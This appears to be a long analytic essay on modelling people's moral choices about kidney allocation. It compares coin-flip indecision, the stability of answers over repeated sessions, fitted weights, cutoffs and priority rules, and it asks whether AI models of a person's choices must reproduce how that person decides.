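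The wording of the option may matter too. If people find coin flips repulsive, some who are undecided won't choose a button that says "Flip a coin". *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models answer kidney allocation questions, tried other descriptions of indecision, including "Both patients deserve the kidney". A survey of people could similarly offer "They are equal", "I can't compare them" and "Nobody should rank them" as separate answers, since someone with any of these views might choose a coin flip.

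### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Ties also arise in the software that runs kidney exchanges, when two sets of exchanges produce the same number of transplants. Freedman and colleagues used their fitted scores only to choose between such sets. Their procedure is a priority order that puts the number of transplants first and a weighted score second, so no patient's score can justify performing one fewer transplant.

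Using the scores only to break ties limits the harm that inaccurate scores can do, but doesn't remove it. Suppose two sets of exchanges would each give forty people a kidney, and the only difference is that one includes a light drinker and the other a heavy drinker. If light drinkers score higher, the heavy drinker loses every time such a tie occurs. A random choice between the two sets would give both patients an even chance without reducing the number of transplants. Respondents who would rather have flipped a coin might object to how the software uses their answers.

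### When people flip the coin

The second experiment in *Indecision Modeling* compared explanations of why people are undecided. Each participant saw forty pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. Of the 132 people who could flip a coin, 26 never did. For each of the other 106, the researchers fitted several models to half the answers and tested them on the other half.

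In the simplest explanation, people flip when the patients' scores are close. If d is A's score minus B's, the probability of flipping is

P(coin) = exp(λ) / (exp(d) + exp(−d) + exp(λ))

where λ is a number that says how attractive the coin is to this person. Suppose λ is 1 for the weigher in the original running example. The scores differ by 0.10, so she flips 57 per cent of the time. If A had three dependents, the scores would differ by 1.70 and she would flip only 32 per cent of the time.

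The other explanations change when the coin becomes attractive:

| When the person flips the coin | People whose answers it predicted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' scores are close | 29 |
| The patients' scores are far apart | 11 |
| Both patients have low scores | 8 |
| Both patients have high scores | 22 |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

A neural network predicted best for another 30 people, a standard logistic model for 5 and random guessing for 1.

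The results are good evidence that close scores are not the only reason people flip a coin. They are weaker evidence about any one person's reason, because the models were fitted to only twenty answers from each person and made similar predictions. The model based on close scores typically gave a probability of about 43 per cent to the answer a person actually chose, compared with 44 per cent for the model based on high scores and 41 per cent for the standard logistic model. Guessing evenly among the three options would give 33 per cent.

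The results also don't rule out that some people flip because the patients' advantages conflict. The model in the last row assumes that people judge each patient only by the feature on which he compares worst with the other. If A is far ahead on two features and slightly behind on the third, the model ignores the two large advantages. It may predict poorly because of this odd assumption about how people choose a patient, even if it is right about why they flip. None of the models represents someone who refuses to rank patients, since all of them assume that people give each patient a score.

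Another 132 people answered the same kind of questions without a coin. The models based on close scores and on distant scores predicted their answers better than the standard logistic model did, which the researchers take to mean that these models describe people's decisions more accurately even when a survey forces a choice. But these two models may have done better because they count the gap between the scores twice, once for A and once against B. The researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1, so the doubling allowed the models to represent firmer choices. The models based on high and low scores, which don't double the gap, predicted no better than the standard one.

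### The same pairs over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues studied indecision by asking people the same questions repeatedly, instead of offering them a coin flip. Participants compared sixty pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions, held on weekdays over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session. The researchers chose three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. They varied which patient was on the left and the order of the features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

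They ran the experiment twice and excluded anyone who had given fewer than 300 answers, which left 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second. In the second study, each repeated pair appeared twice per session, up to twenty times in all.

Stability is the share of presentations in which someone chose the patient she chose more often. A person who picked A sixteen times out of twenty, or B sixteen times, would be 80 per cent stable. The table gives the results of the second study, which included both shared comparisons from the kidney interviews:

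| Pair | Responses favouring A | Average stability | Average time for usual answer | Average time for the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2%, 99.7% and 0.5% | 99.0% to 99.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Second interview comparison | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Running example | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Remaining controversial pair | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

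In the first study, people agreed about two of the three pairs meant to be controversial. Their answers to the third were stable 89.7 per cent of the time. People changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10 to 18 per cent of the time according to the abstract, but 10 to 14 per cent according to the detailed results.

The averages conceal large differences between people. In the second study, only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs. On the running example, 15 people always gave the same answer, while 4 were less than 60 per cent stable. (The published counts for this pair add up to 55 people instead of 52, so they are slightly off.)

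Someone who flipped a coin all twenty times would be about 59 per cent stable on average, rather than 50, because stability is the share of choices that went to whichever patient was chosen more often. About half of such people would fall below 60 per cent. Four participants did, which suggests that roughly eight were choosing as if at random. The invented weigher, with her 52 per cent chance of choosing A, would look almost the same as those eight. Most participants chose the same patient much more consistently than she would, so the nearly even split on the running example came mainly from disagreement between people.

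### What makes an answer unstable

Haste does not seem to explain the changed answers, since people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones in all three controversial pairs. Accidental clicks are also an unlikely explanation, because people in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time. The number of differences between the patients does not explain much either. The patients in one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, and people were 99 per cent stable on it.

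Boerstler and colleagues found that the stability of people's answers was most clearly linked to difficulty. They fitted a weighted model to each person's answers and measured difficulty by the gap between the two patients' scores in each repeated pair, with smaller gaps meaning harder choices. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

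One would expect this correlation if people waver when a decision is close, but part of it may come from the method. The researchers inferred each pair's difficulty from weights fitted to all the answers, rather than asking participants. Those answers included the ones to the repeated pairs, which made up a fifth of each session in the second study. If someone chose A half the time in one of these pairs, her answers would pull the model towards giving both patients the same score. Fitting the weights only to the other pairs would have avoided this.

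They also tested whether a person's whole way of deciding changed between sessions. They trained a separate model on each session's answers, had each model decide every possible pair of patients, and counted how often two models agreed. Using random forests, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, they found these average levels of agreement:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
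|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of a simulated person with a fixed priority order | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The researchers see the gap between the first and last rows as evidence that participants changed their decision-making model between sessions. However, the simulated person never made a mistake or wavered. A real person could keep the same weights for two weeks and still answer some close pairs differently each day, so models trained on those answers would differ more than the simulated person's models. A better comparison would be with simulated people who have fixed weights but choose with as much noise as the participants.

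People agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with others, but this probably understates the difference. The models of different people in the middle row learned from all of each person's sessions, while each model in the top row learned from only one session. With that little data, the models of different people would probably have agreed less.

### Noise, a new rule or a change of mind

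The changed answers have at least three possible explanations. The patients' scores may be so close that small random influences decide between them. People may use different rules on different days. Or they may change their minds about what matters, as four people did during the kidney interviews.

The high stability on easy pairs seems to favour noise near a tie, since random influences should rarely overturn a large difference. But people who switched rules would also have been stable on those pairs. The table shows whom someone would choose if she went by a single feature, turning to the others only to break a tie:

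| Pair | Years of life first | Waiting time first | Dependents first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second interview comparison | A | B | A |
| Running example | B | A | A |
| Remaining controversial pair | B | A | B |
| Each easy pair | The popular patient | The popular patient | The popular patient |

Someone who switched from deciding by years of life to deciding by waiting time would reverse their answers to all three controversial pairs and none of the easy ones. Noise would usually affect the answer to each controversial pair separately. Researchers could therefore check whether a person's answers to different pairs tend to change in the same session. The published stability analysis treats each pair on its own, so it doesn't test this.

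A change of mind should leave a different pattern from noise. Someone who decided halfway through that dependents shouldn't count might choose A in the running example for a week and B from then on. Her two answers within a session would nearly always agree, while noise would make them differ about as often as answers from different days. Boerstler and colleagues showed pairs twice per session to test this, but their stability figures combine all the presentations.

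Noise near a tie is the best-supported explanation for now, mainly because it also fits the longer time people took to give their unusual answers. A lasting change of mind would not obviously make those answers slower. But the evidence does not exclude changes of rule, and different people may waver for different reasons.

Someone whose answers change near a tie isn't necessarily weighing features either. Participant P4 considered dependents only when the years of life were close. If P4 saw a ten-year gap as close on some days but not on others, P4 would sometimes choose A and sometimes B in the running example, without ever weighing years against dependents.

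## What a few fitted parameters keep and lose

Weights fitted to a person's answers can predict most of her choices even if she used cutoffs or a priority order. A model that allows such rules might describe her better, but its extra complexity is justified only if it improves the predictions or the explanation. Cousins and colleagues built such a model for kidney choices and compared it with ordinary weights fitted to the same answers.

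### Editing each feature, then adding up

In the first stage of the model, an editing function turns a patient's value on each feature into a score. A computer learns the shape of this function from the person's answers. For dependents, it might learn a step at the first dependent, which is a cutoff, or a straight line, which is a fixed weight. In the second stage, a fixed rule adds up the scores and compares the totals:

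P(A) = g((f₁(a₁) + … + fₙ(aₙ)) − (f₁(b₁) + … + fₙ(bₙ)))

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, f₁ is that feature's editing function, and g is an S-shaped curve such as the logistic choice rule. This is the additive model, with g turning the difference in scores into a probability. The model can allow for a feature interaction by letting one feature determine which editing functions apply to the others.

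Cousins and colleagues derive this form from four requirements:

1. Swapping the patients' positions makes no difference to the choice.
2. The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other patient against whom the chooser would pick the first one with exactly that probability.
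4. The effect of changing two features at once follows from the effects of changing each alone.

Weakening the fourth requirement gives the model with an interaction. Under the logistic rule, the second requirement means odds multiply. Someone who chooses X over Y 60 per cent of the time, and Y over Z equally often, has odds of 1.5 to 1 in each pair. Her odds of choosing X over Z must then be 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69 per cent.

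The researchers describe the second requirement as weaker than assuming transitive preferences, but they also prove that the first three requirements together give every patient a single score, which rules out cycles. They cite Tversky's experiments as a reason to prefer weak requirements, yet the resulting model can't represent the circular choices he was looking for.

Their proof also rules out choices made with certainty, so the model can only approximate someone who follows a strict priority order and picks the same patient every time. The third requirement can't hold exactly in a survey either, because the number of possible patients is finite. With four features that take three values each, there are 81. The requirements therefore make the model plausible, but experiments are needed to test whether it describes people.

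### The same predictions with a different explanation

Cousins and colleagues used answers from 15 participants in the first study by Boerstler and colleagues and 40 in the second. They left out the repeated pairs, which still gave them an average of about 383 answers per person in the first study and 330 in the second. They fitted each model to 70 per cent of a person's answers and predicted the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. They also simulated five people who followed rules taken from the kidney interviews, with 1,000 answers each. The models predicted these shares of the held-out answers correctly:

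| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated rule-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Weighted model (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On the real answers, the two-stage model did no better than ordinary weights in the first study and one percentage point better in the second, which is about one answer per person in the test set. It had a clearer advantage of four points on the simulated answers, but most of that came from allowing curves, since a standard additive model was only one point behind.

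One simulated chooser, DM1, gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. Random noise then shifts the difference in points. The two-stage model recovered both the jump at the first dependent and the rise after six years of waiting, which a straight line cannot represent. But it predicted only 76 per cent of DM1's choices, compared with 74 per cent for the weighted model and 68 per cent for a decision tree. The noise limits every model's accuracy because it reverses a one-point lead about 16 per cent of the time and decides every tie.

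The researchers also describe a real participant from the first study, P4 (not the P4 of the kidney interviews). According to the two-stage model, this person cared most about dependents and drinking, and hardly at all about past crimes. The model also showed that the first dependent mattered much more than the second, and that years of life counted only for patients without dependents. The weighted model showed only that dependents and drinking were important and crimes were not. It predicted 76 per cent of this person's answers, and the two-stage model predicted 78 per cent.

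For a typical participant in that study, two percentage points are about two answers in a test set of 115. On these data, the cutoffs changed the explanation of this person's choices far more than the predictions. A patient's second dependent counts as much as the first in the weighted model, but very little in the two-stage model.

The survey's design helps explain this. Patients in the first study had zero, one or two dependents. If each number is equally likely, only two-ninths of pairs match a patient who has one dependent with a patient who has two. A cutoff and a straight line differ most in these pairs, but the difference changes the predicted choice only if the other features leave the patients nearly tied. People also change some of their answers from day to day, so a better model can improve the predictions only a little.

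The better explanation may not be the true one. With DM1, the researchers knew the rule and could check that the model had found it. They couldn't check P4's editing functions this way because the survey recorded only P4's choices, and a gain of about two answers is weak evidence for so many details.

### Rules that the fitted model cannot express

A flexible editing function can take many shapes, but the two stages still limit which ways of deciding the fitted model can reproduce:

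| What the chooser does | Can the fitted model reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Counts dependents as yes or no | Yes |
| Counts each further year of life for less | Yes |
| Considers years of life only for patients without dependents | Yes, with an interaction |
| Follows a strict priority order | Yes, over the few values that a survey uses |
| Ignores gaps of five years or less | Not in general |
| Tallies the features that favour each patient | Not in general |
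| Ranks normal weight above both underweight and obesity | No |

The model scores each patient separately, so it can learn a cutoff on a patient's own value but not the cycles that difference thresholds and tallying can produce.

Cousins and colleagues call the second stage of their fitted model tallying, but it adds learned scores instead of counting advantages. Their five simulated choosers include one pure tallier, DM5, the only chooser for which their model predicted no better than both ordinary weights and a neural network.

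The last row fails because the researchers required every editing function either to rise throughout or to fall throughout. This requirement is sensible for years of life but less so for the weight scale in the running example, where patient A is underweight and patient B is obese, because a chooser might reasonably count both conditions against a patient.

### How much information a rule takes

Describing people who follow rules often takes less information than describing people who weigh features. Five features can be put in strict priority order in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, so recording one order takes less than 7 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Recording whether more of each feature counts for or against a patient takes another 5 bits. Five weights with two digits each take about 33 bits.

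A cutoff also takes few bits to record. If patients have between zero and three dependents, there are only three places to put the cutoff, so recording it takes under 2 bits. Recording which of four kinds of rule the person follows takes exactly 2.

Researchers need more parameters when they don't know the model's form and have to learn it. For the four features in the first study, the weighted model has four weights. A free editing function for each feature needs eight parameters in total, because each feature has three values and the lowest can be set at zero. If one feature determines which functions apply to the other three, the total is 20. Giving each of the 81 possible patients a separate score would take 80. Most of these parameters allow for patterns that the person may not use, and someone who knew her rule could often state it in a sentence instead.

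Real rules are usually messier than a strict order. Each exception, such as P3's for patients near death, lengthens the description, and a rule with enough exceptions might take more space than five weights. But having few parameters doesn't by itself make a poor representation likely. The greater danger is choosing the wrong kind of model, a mistake that may go unnoticed until the model has to predict a new kind of case.

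### A patient with six dependents

Suppose a chooser values each year of life at 0.1 and having any dependents at 0.8, however many there are, and follows the logistic choice rule. A survey shows her patients who would gain 10 or 20 years and have between zero and three dependents, with every combination equally common. If a researcher fits a weighted model to a very large number of her answers, the weights are about 0.1 per year and about 0.24 per dependent. The weight per dependent is a compromise between the increase of 0.8 for the first dependent and no increase for any others.

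Now let patient B gain 20 years and have one dependent, while patient A gains 10 years and has a varying number:

| A's dependents | How often she chooses A | How often the fitted weights predict A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 22% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 32% |
| 3 | 27% | 37% |
| 6 | 27% | 55% |

Within the survey, the weights never rank the wrong patient higher. They sometimes give one patient a slight lead when she is indifferent, and some probabilities are off by up to about ten points, but a researcher would need well over a hundred answers to the pair in the fourth row to notice. With six dependents, the model gives A the higher probability, but she still chooses B almost three times out of four. Testing the model on held-out answers from the same survey would not have revealed this error, because the survey includes no patients with six dependents.

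A more flexible model doesn't automatically solve this. An editing function that learned scores for zero, one, two and three dependents has no score for six, so somebody has to decide how to extend it. The chooser's own rule, "any dependents count the same", covers six. It may still be wrong about her, because she might never have thought about a patient with six dependents and might change her mind on seeing one, so the researcher should ask her about such a patient.

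### Choosing questions with the wrong model in mind

If someone follows a strict order of five features, a researcher can find it with seven pairs of options, because five items can be sorted in at most seven comparisons when each comparison is chosen based on the earlier results. In each pair, A is better on one feature, B is better on another, and they are equal on the rest, so the choice shows which of the two features the person ranks higher. But a person who weighs features would also answer these seven questions, and the researcher would end up with a priority order for someone who doesn't have one.

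Active learning chooses each question based on the previous answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested what happens when the assumed form is wrong. They simulated people answering between 5 and 50 questions and always fitted a weighted model to the answers. They compared two versions of active learning with picking questions at random. One version asked about the pair of patients closest to the point where the current model would switch its choice. The other asked the question whose answer was expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty about the person's preferences.

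Some of the simulated people used short decision trees made of a few if-then rules. When there were few features, active learning predicted their choices no better than random questions did, and sometimes worse. With many features, the second version had a marginal advantage after 30 questions. For people whose features interacted, active learning still helped if the interactions were few relative to the number of features. It also lost its advantage as the survey left out more of the features a person used.

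Both versions select questions that would be informative if the person weighed features, so they can keep refining an exchange rate between years of life and dependents for someone who has none. In another simulation by Keswani and colleagues, people began by weighing all the features and later switched to using only the most important one. With five features and a switch after ten questions, the second version recovered within about ten more questions. With ten features and a later switch, both versions did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they still relied on answers from before the switch.

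These results come entirely from simulations, so they don't show how large the problem is for real people. The researchers suggest fitting a wider class of models that includes both weights and trees, but acknowledge that this makes it harder to choose questions efficiently. One approach is to look for questions on which rival models disagree, rather than questions that refine a single model.

### Learning which kind of rule a person uses

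Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) automated this approach in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*. In their system, language models write rival theories as computer programs and design an experiment for which the theories predict different results. The system runs the experiment on people recruited online, and a language model then revises the weaker theory. Participants chose between two products based on expert ratings. Each expert had a stated validity, a number indicating their reliability.

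In the first run with people, each rating was simply 0 or 1. Over ten experiments with 25 participants each, the most successful theory was a weighted model with one extra number:

weight of an expert = validityᵏ

If k is 0, every expert has a weight of 1 and the person is tallying. If k is 1, she weighs the experts by their validity. With validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a k of 5 is enough to reproduce take-the-best, because the weights are then about 0.59, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.08, and each is larger than the sum of those after it. One fitted number can therefore represent the kind of rule a person uses, with intermediate values for people who fall between the kinds. This theory predicted choices in an older experiment better than tallying, take-the-best or plain weighting did.

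It would be harder to apply to choices between kidney patients. The experts' validities gave everyone the same order of importance, but people disagree about the order when choosing between patients, so a researcher would have to estimate it for each person along with k. Jagadish and colleagues also judged the theories by how well they predicted how often the whole group chose each product, not by how well they predicted each participant's choices.

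Their second run used ratings on a longer scale and ended with two theories that fitted equally well. In one, each further point on the scale adds less than the one before. In the other, people apply a cutoff to each rating and then add up weights. The researchers preferred the first, partly because the cutoff theory predicted a nearly even split for 54 per cent of the pairs, compared with 20 per cent for the first.

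They then tested this theory on new participants. When one product was one point better low on the scale and the other was one point better high on the scale, people chose the first 58 per cent of the time. This is good evidence against value rising in a straight line with ratings, but weak evidence against cutoffs. Someone who cares mainly whether a rating is above zero would make the same choice, and the planned comparisons were with plain weighting, tallying and take-the-best. A smooth curve for a group can also hide individual cutoffs. If half the people have a cutoff at one point, 30 per cent at two and 20 per cent at three, the average score rises by steps of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which looks like diminishing returns.

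People's own words might help separate such theories. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, a language model wrote a separate program for each of 72 people who had made 19 risky choices while thinking aloud. For about 60 per cent of people, the program based on both speech and choices fitted the ten held-out choices better than the one based on choices alone. For 69 per cent, it also belonged to a different family, most often switching from comparing the options directly to first working out a value for each. Speech therefore seems to affect the form of the model more than its fit. However, the search used the held-out choices to select the best program, so the improvement may not carry over to new choices. Some changes of family may also be due to chance, since two searches based on the same choices could end differently.

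A more direct test turns a person's description of their strategy into a program and checks whether it predicts what they did. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) applied this test to pairs of people who had to coordinate their choices. After the task, a participant wrote a message about the strategy. A language model sorted the messages by how fully they specified a strategy and turned those that were detailed enough into programs. If a message described taking turns but not who went first, the model wrote one program for each possibility.

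Researchers could do the same with the kidney interviews. Keswani and colleagues propose adding short interviews to surveys. With both, researchers could write a program from each person's explanation, fit weights to half of her survey answers, and compare how well the program and the weights predict the other half. If they predict about equally well, as the cutoffs and weights did for the survey participants, new cases outside the survey's range would be a better test.

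### Whether a stand-in has to decide as the person does

In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues argue that whether a model decides the way a person does can matter even more than whether it makes the same choices. Participant P8 worried about AI systems because "they don't have my thought process." The researchers also cite a study by Lima and colleagues, in which people expected AI tools to justify moral decisions as fully as humans do. Cousins and colleagues add that users have to understand how a model decides before they can judge it, because kidney allocation has no known correct answers.

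The opposing view is that accurate prediction is enough. If a model always chooses the same patient as the person it models, patients are no worse off when it reaches that choice differently. Cousins and colleagues accept this for applications such as online recommendations. Keswani and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted only predictions might use a neural network or a random forest. They object that such models process information differently from people, so explanations produced afterwards are unlikely to show that the model decides as a person does.

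On the survey data, a readable model with ordinary weights predicted people's answers at least as well as the neural network and better than the random forest. But Keswani and colleagues point out that a readable model can still give the wrong reasons. An explanation from a weighted model might be that A got the kidney partly because she has two dependents and B has only one. Interview participant P18, who cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many, could understand this explanation and still reject it.

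A model can meet the demand for justification without copying the person's process, though. Members of a committee can reach a decision by different routes and then agree on reasons that all of them accept. A person may likewise accept weights she never used, and most interviewees said that priority weights best matched the way they decided. She can fairly demand that the model's reasons be ones she would stand by. This is easier to check than whether the model follows her process, because researchers can show her the reasons and ask.

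The process matters even to someone who cares only about prediction. With up to three dependents, the fitted weights in the invented survey favoured the right patient, but with six they did not. For most of the people tested so far, weights are accurate enough on more pairs from the same survey. But accuracy on any patients the model might be given also depends on the form of the rule, and the survey's accuracy figures can't show that weights are enough for that.

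The same dispute arises over language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that further training on a small number of human decisions often brought language models' kidney allocation choices closer to people's. This agreement reveals little about how the models reach their choices. *MoReBench* (2025) instead evaluates the reasoning that models write out, because a moral dilemma can have several defensible answers. It uses more than 23,000 criteria, which include identifying the relevant considerations and weighing trade-offs. Rewarding models for weighing trade-offs partly prejudges whether they should weigh features or follow rules, since a model that faithfully followed someone's strict priority order might lose marks for it.

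### A shortcut or the value behind it

Even if a model should decide as a person does, it shouldn't necessarily copy that person's cutoffs. P18 didn't distinguish one dependent from two because the suffering is enormous in both cases, which is a moral view. But P18 also said, "I don't know how I feel about weighing sort of that against each other", which sounds more like a wish to avoid a difficult comparison. If the cutoff expresses a moral view, a model that counts every dependent misrepresents P18. But if P18 used it to avoid a difficult comparison, a model that copies it could leave out children P18 cares about.

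People often use simple rules to save effort, but a computer can easily track five features. This is a reason for a model to use the value behind a shortcut instead of the shortcut itself, though someone would have to decide what that value is. A researcher who decides that P18 "really" cares about the number of suffering children has replaced P18's stated rule with the researcher's own theory. Keswani and colleagues prefer to keep people's heuristics and remove only accidental features, such as noise in how someone applies a well-considered rule.

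Cousins and colleagues say their requirements describe an ideal process, the one a person would follow without internal or external constraints, but they ask whether a model should match this ideal or what people actually do. Their model rules out circular choices, which they count among people's departures from the ideal. It keeps cutoffs, although they say that such rules are often simple because people use them to reduce mental effort. If limited attention counts as a constraint, the ideal process might also exclude some cutoffs.

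There is also evidence that the rule people use depends on the situation. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) discusses an experiment in which people judged options by their attributes. People who knew which attributes mattered more, but not whether they counted for or against an option, relied on one attribute. People who knew only the directions weighted the attributes equally, and people who knew neither used a weighted combination. Unlike moral choices, these judgments had correct answers. Still, if a person changes her rule when her information changes, a model that copies her rule from one survey may not represent her in another.

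To test whether a cutoff is a shortcut for avoiding a difficult trade-off, researchers could present a choice without one. They could show P18 two patients who differ only in their number of dependents, one and four, and offer a coin flip as a third option. If P18 flips the coin, the cutoff is probably a moral view. If P18 picks the patient with four, the number of dependents matters, at least as a tie-breaker, and further pairs could show how many years of life it can outweigh.

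Another test changes the facts that connect a feature to a value. Several interviewees based their cutoff for waiting time on the average life expectancy on dialysis. A researcher could tell them that new treatment had raised this average to fifteen years. Someone who uses the cutoff to identify patients in urgent need should then move it. Someone who thinks that waiting five years is long enough to deserve priority should keep it. A model with the original cutoff would be wrong about the first person and right about the second, even if both had given identical answers to the original survey.

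Finally, researchers could show a person the pairs for which her stated rule and a model of the supposed value lead to different choices, give a short argument for each choice, and ask which she stands by. Her answers could depend on how persuasive the arguments are, so different people should write them and the order should vary. She may also reject both choices once she sees what they imply. Neither the cutoff nor the weights fitted to her earlier answers would then represent her judgment, and the researchers would have to ask her again.
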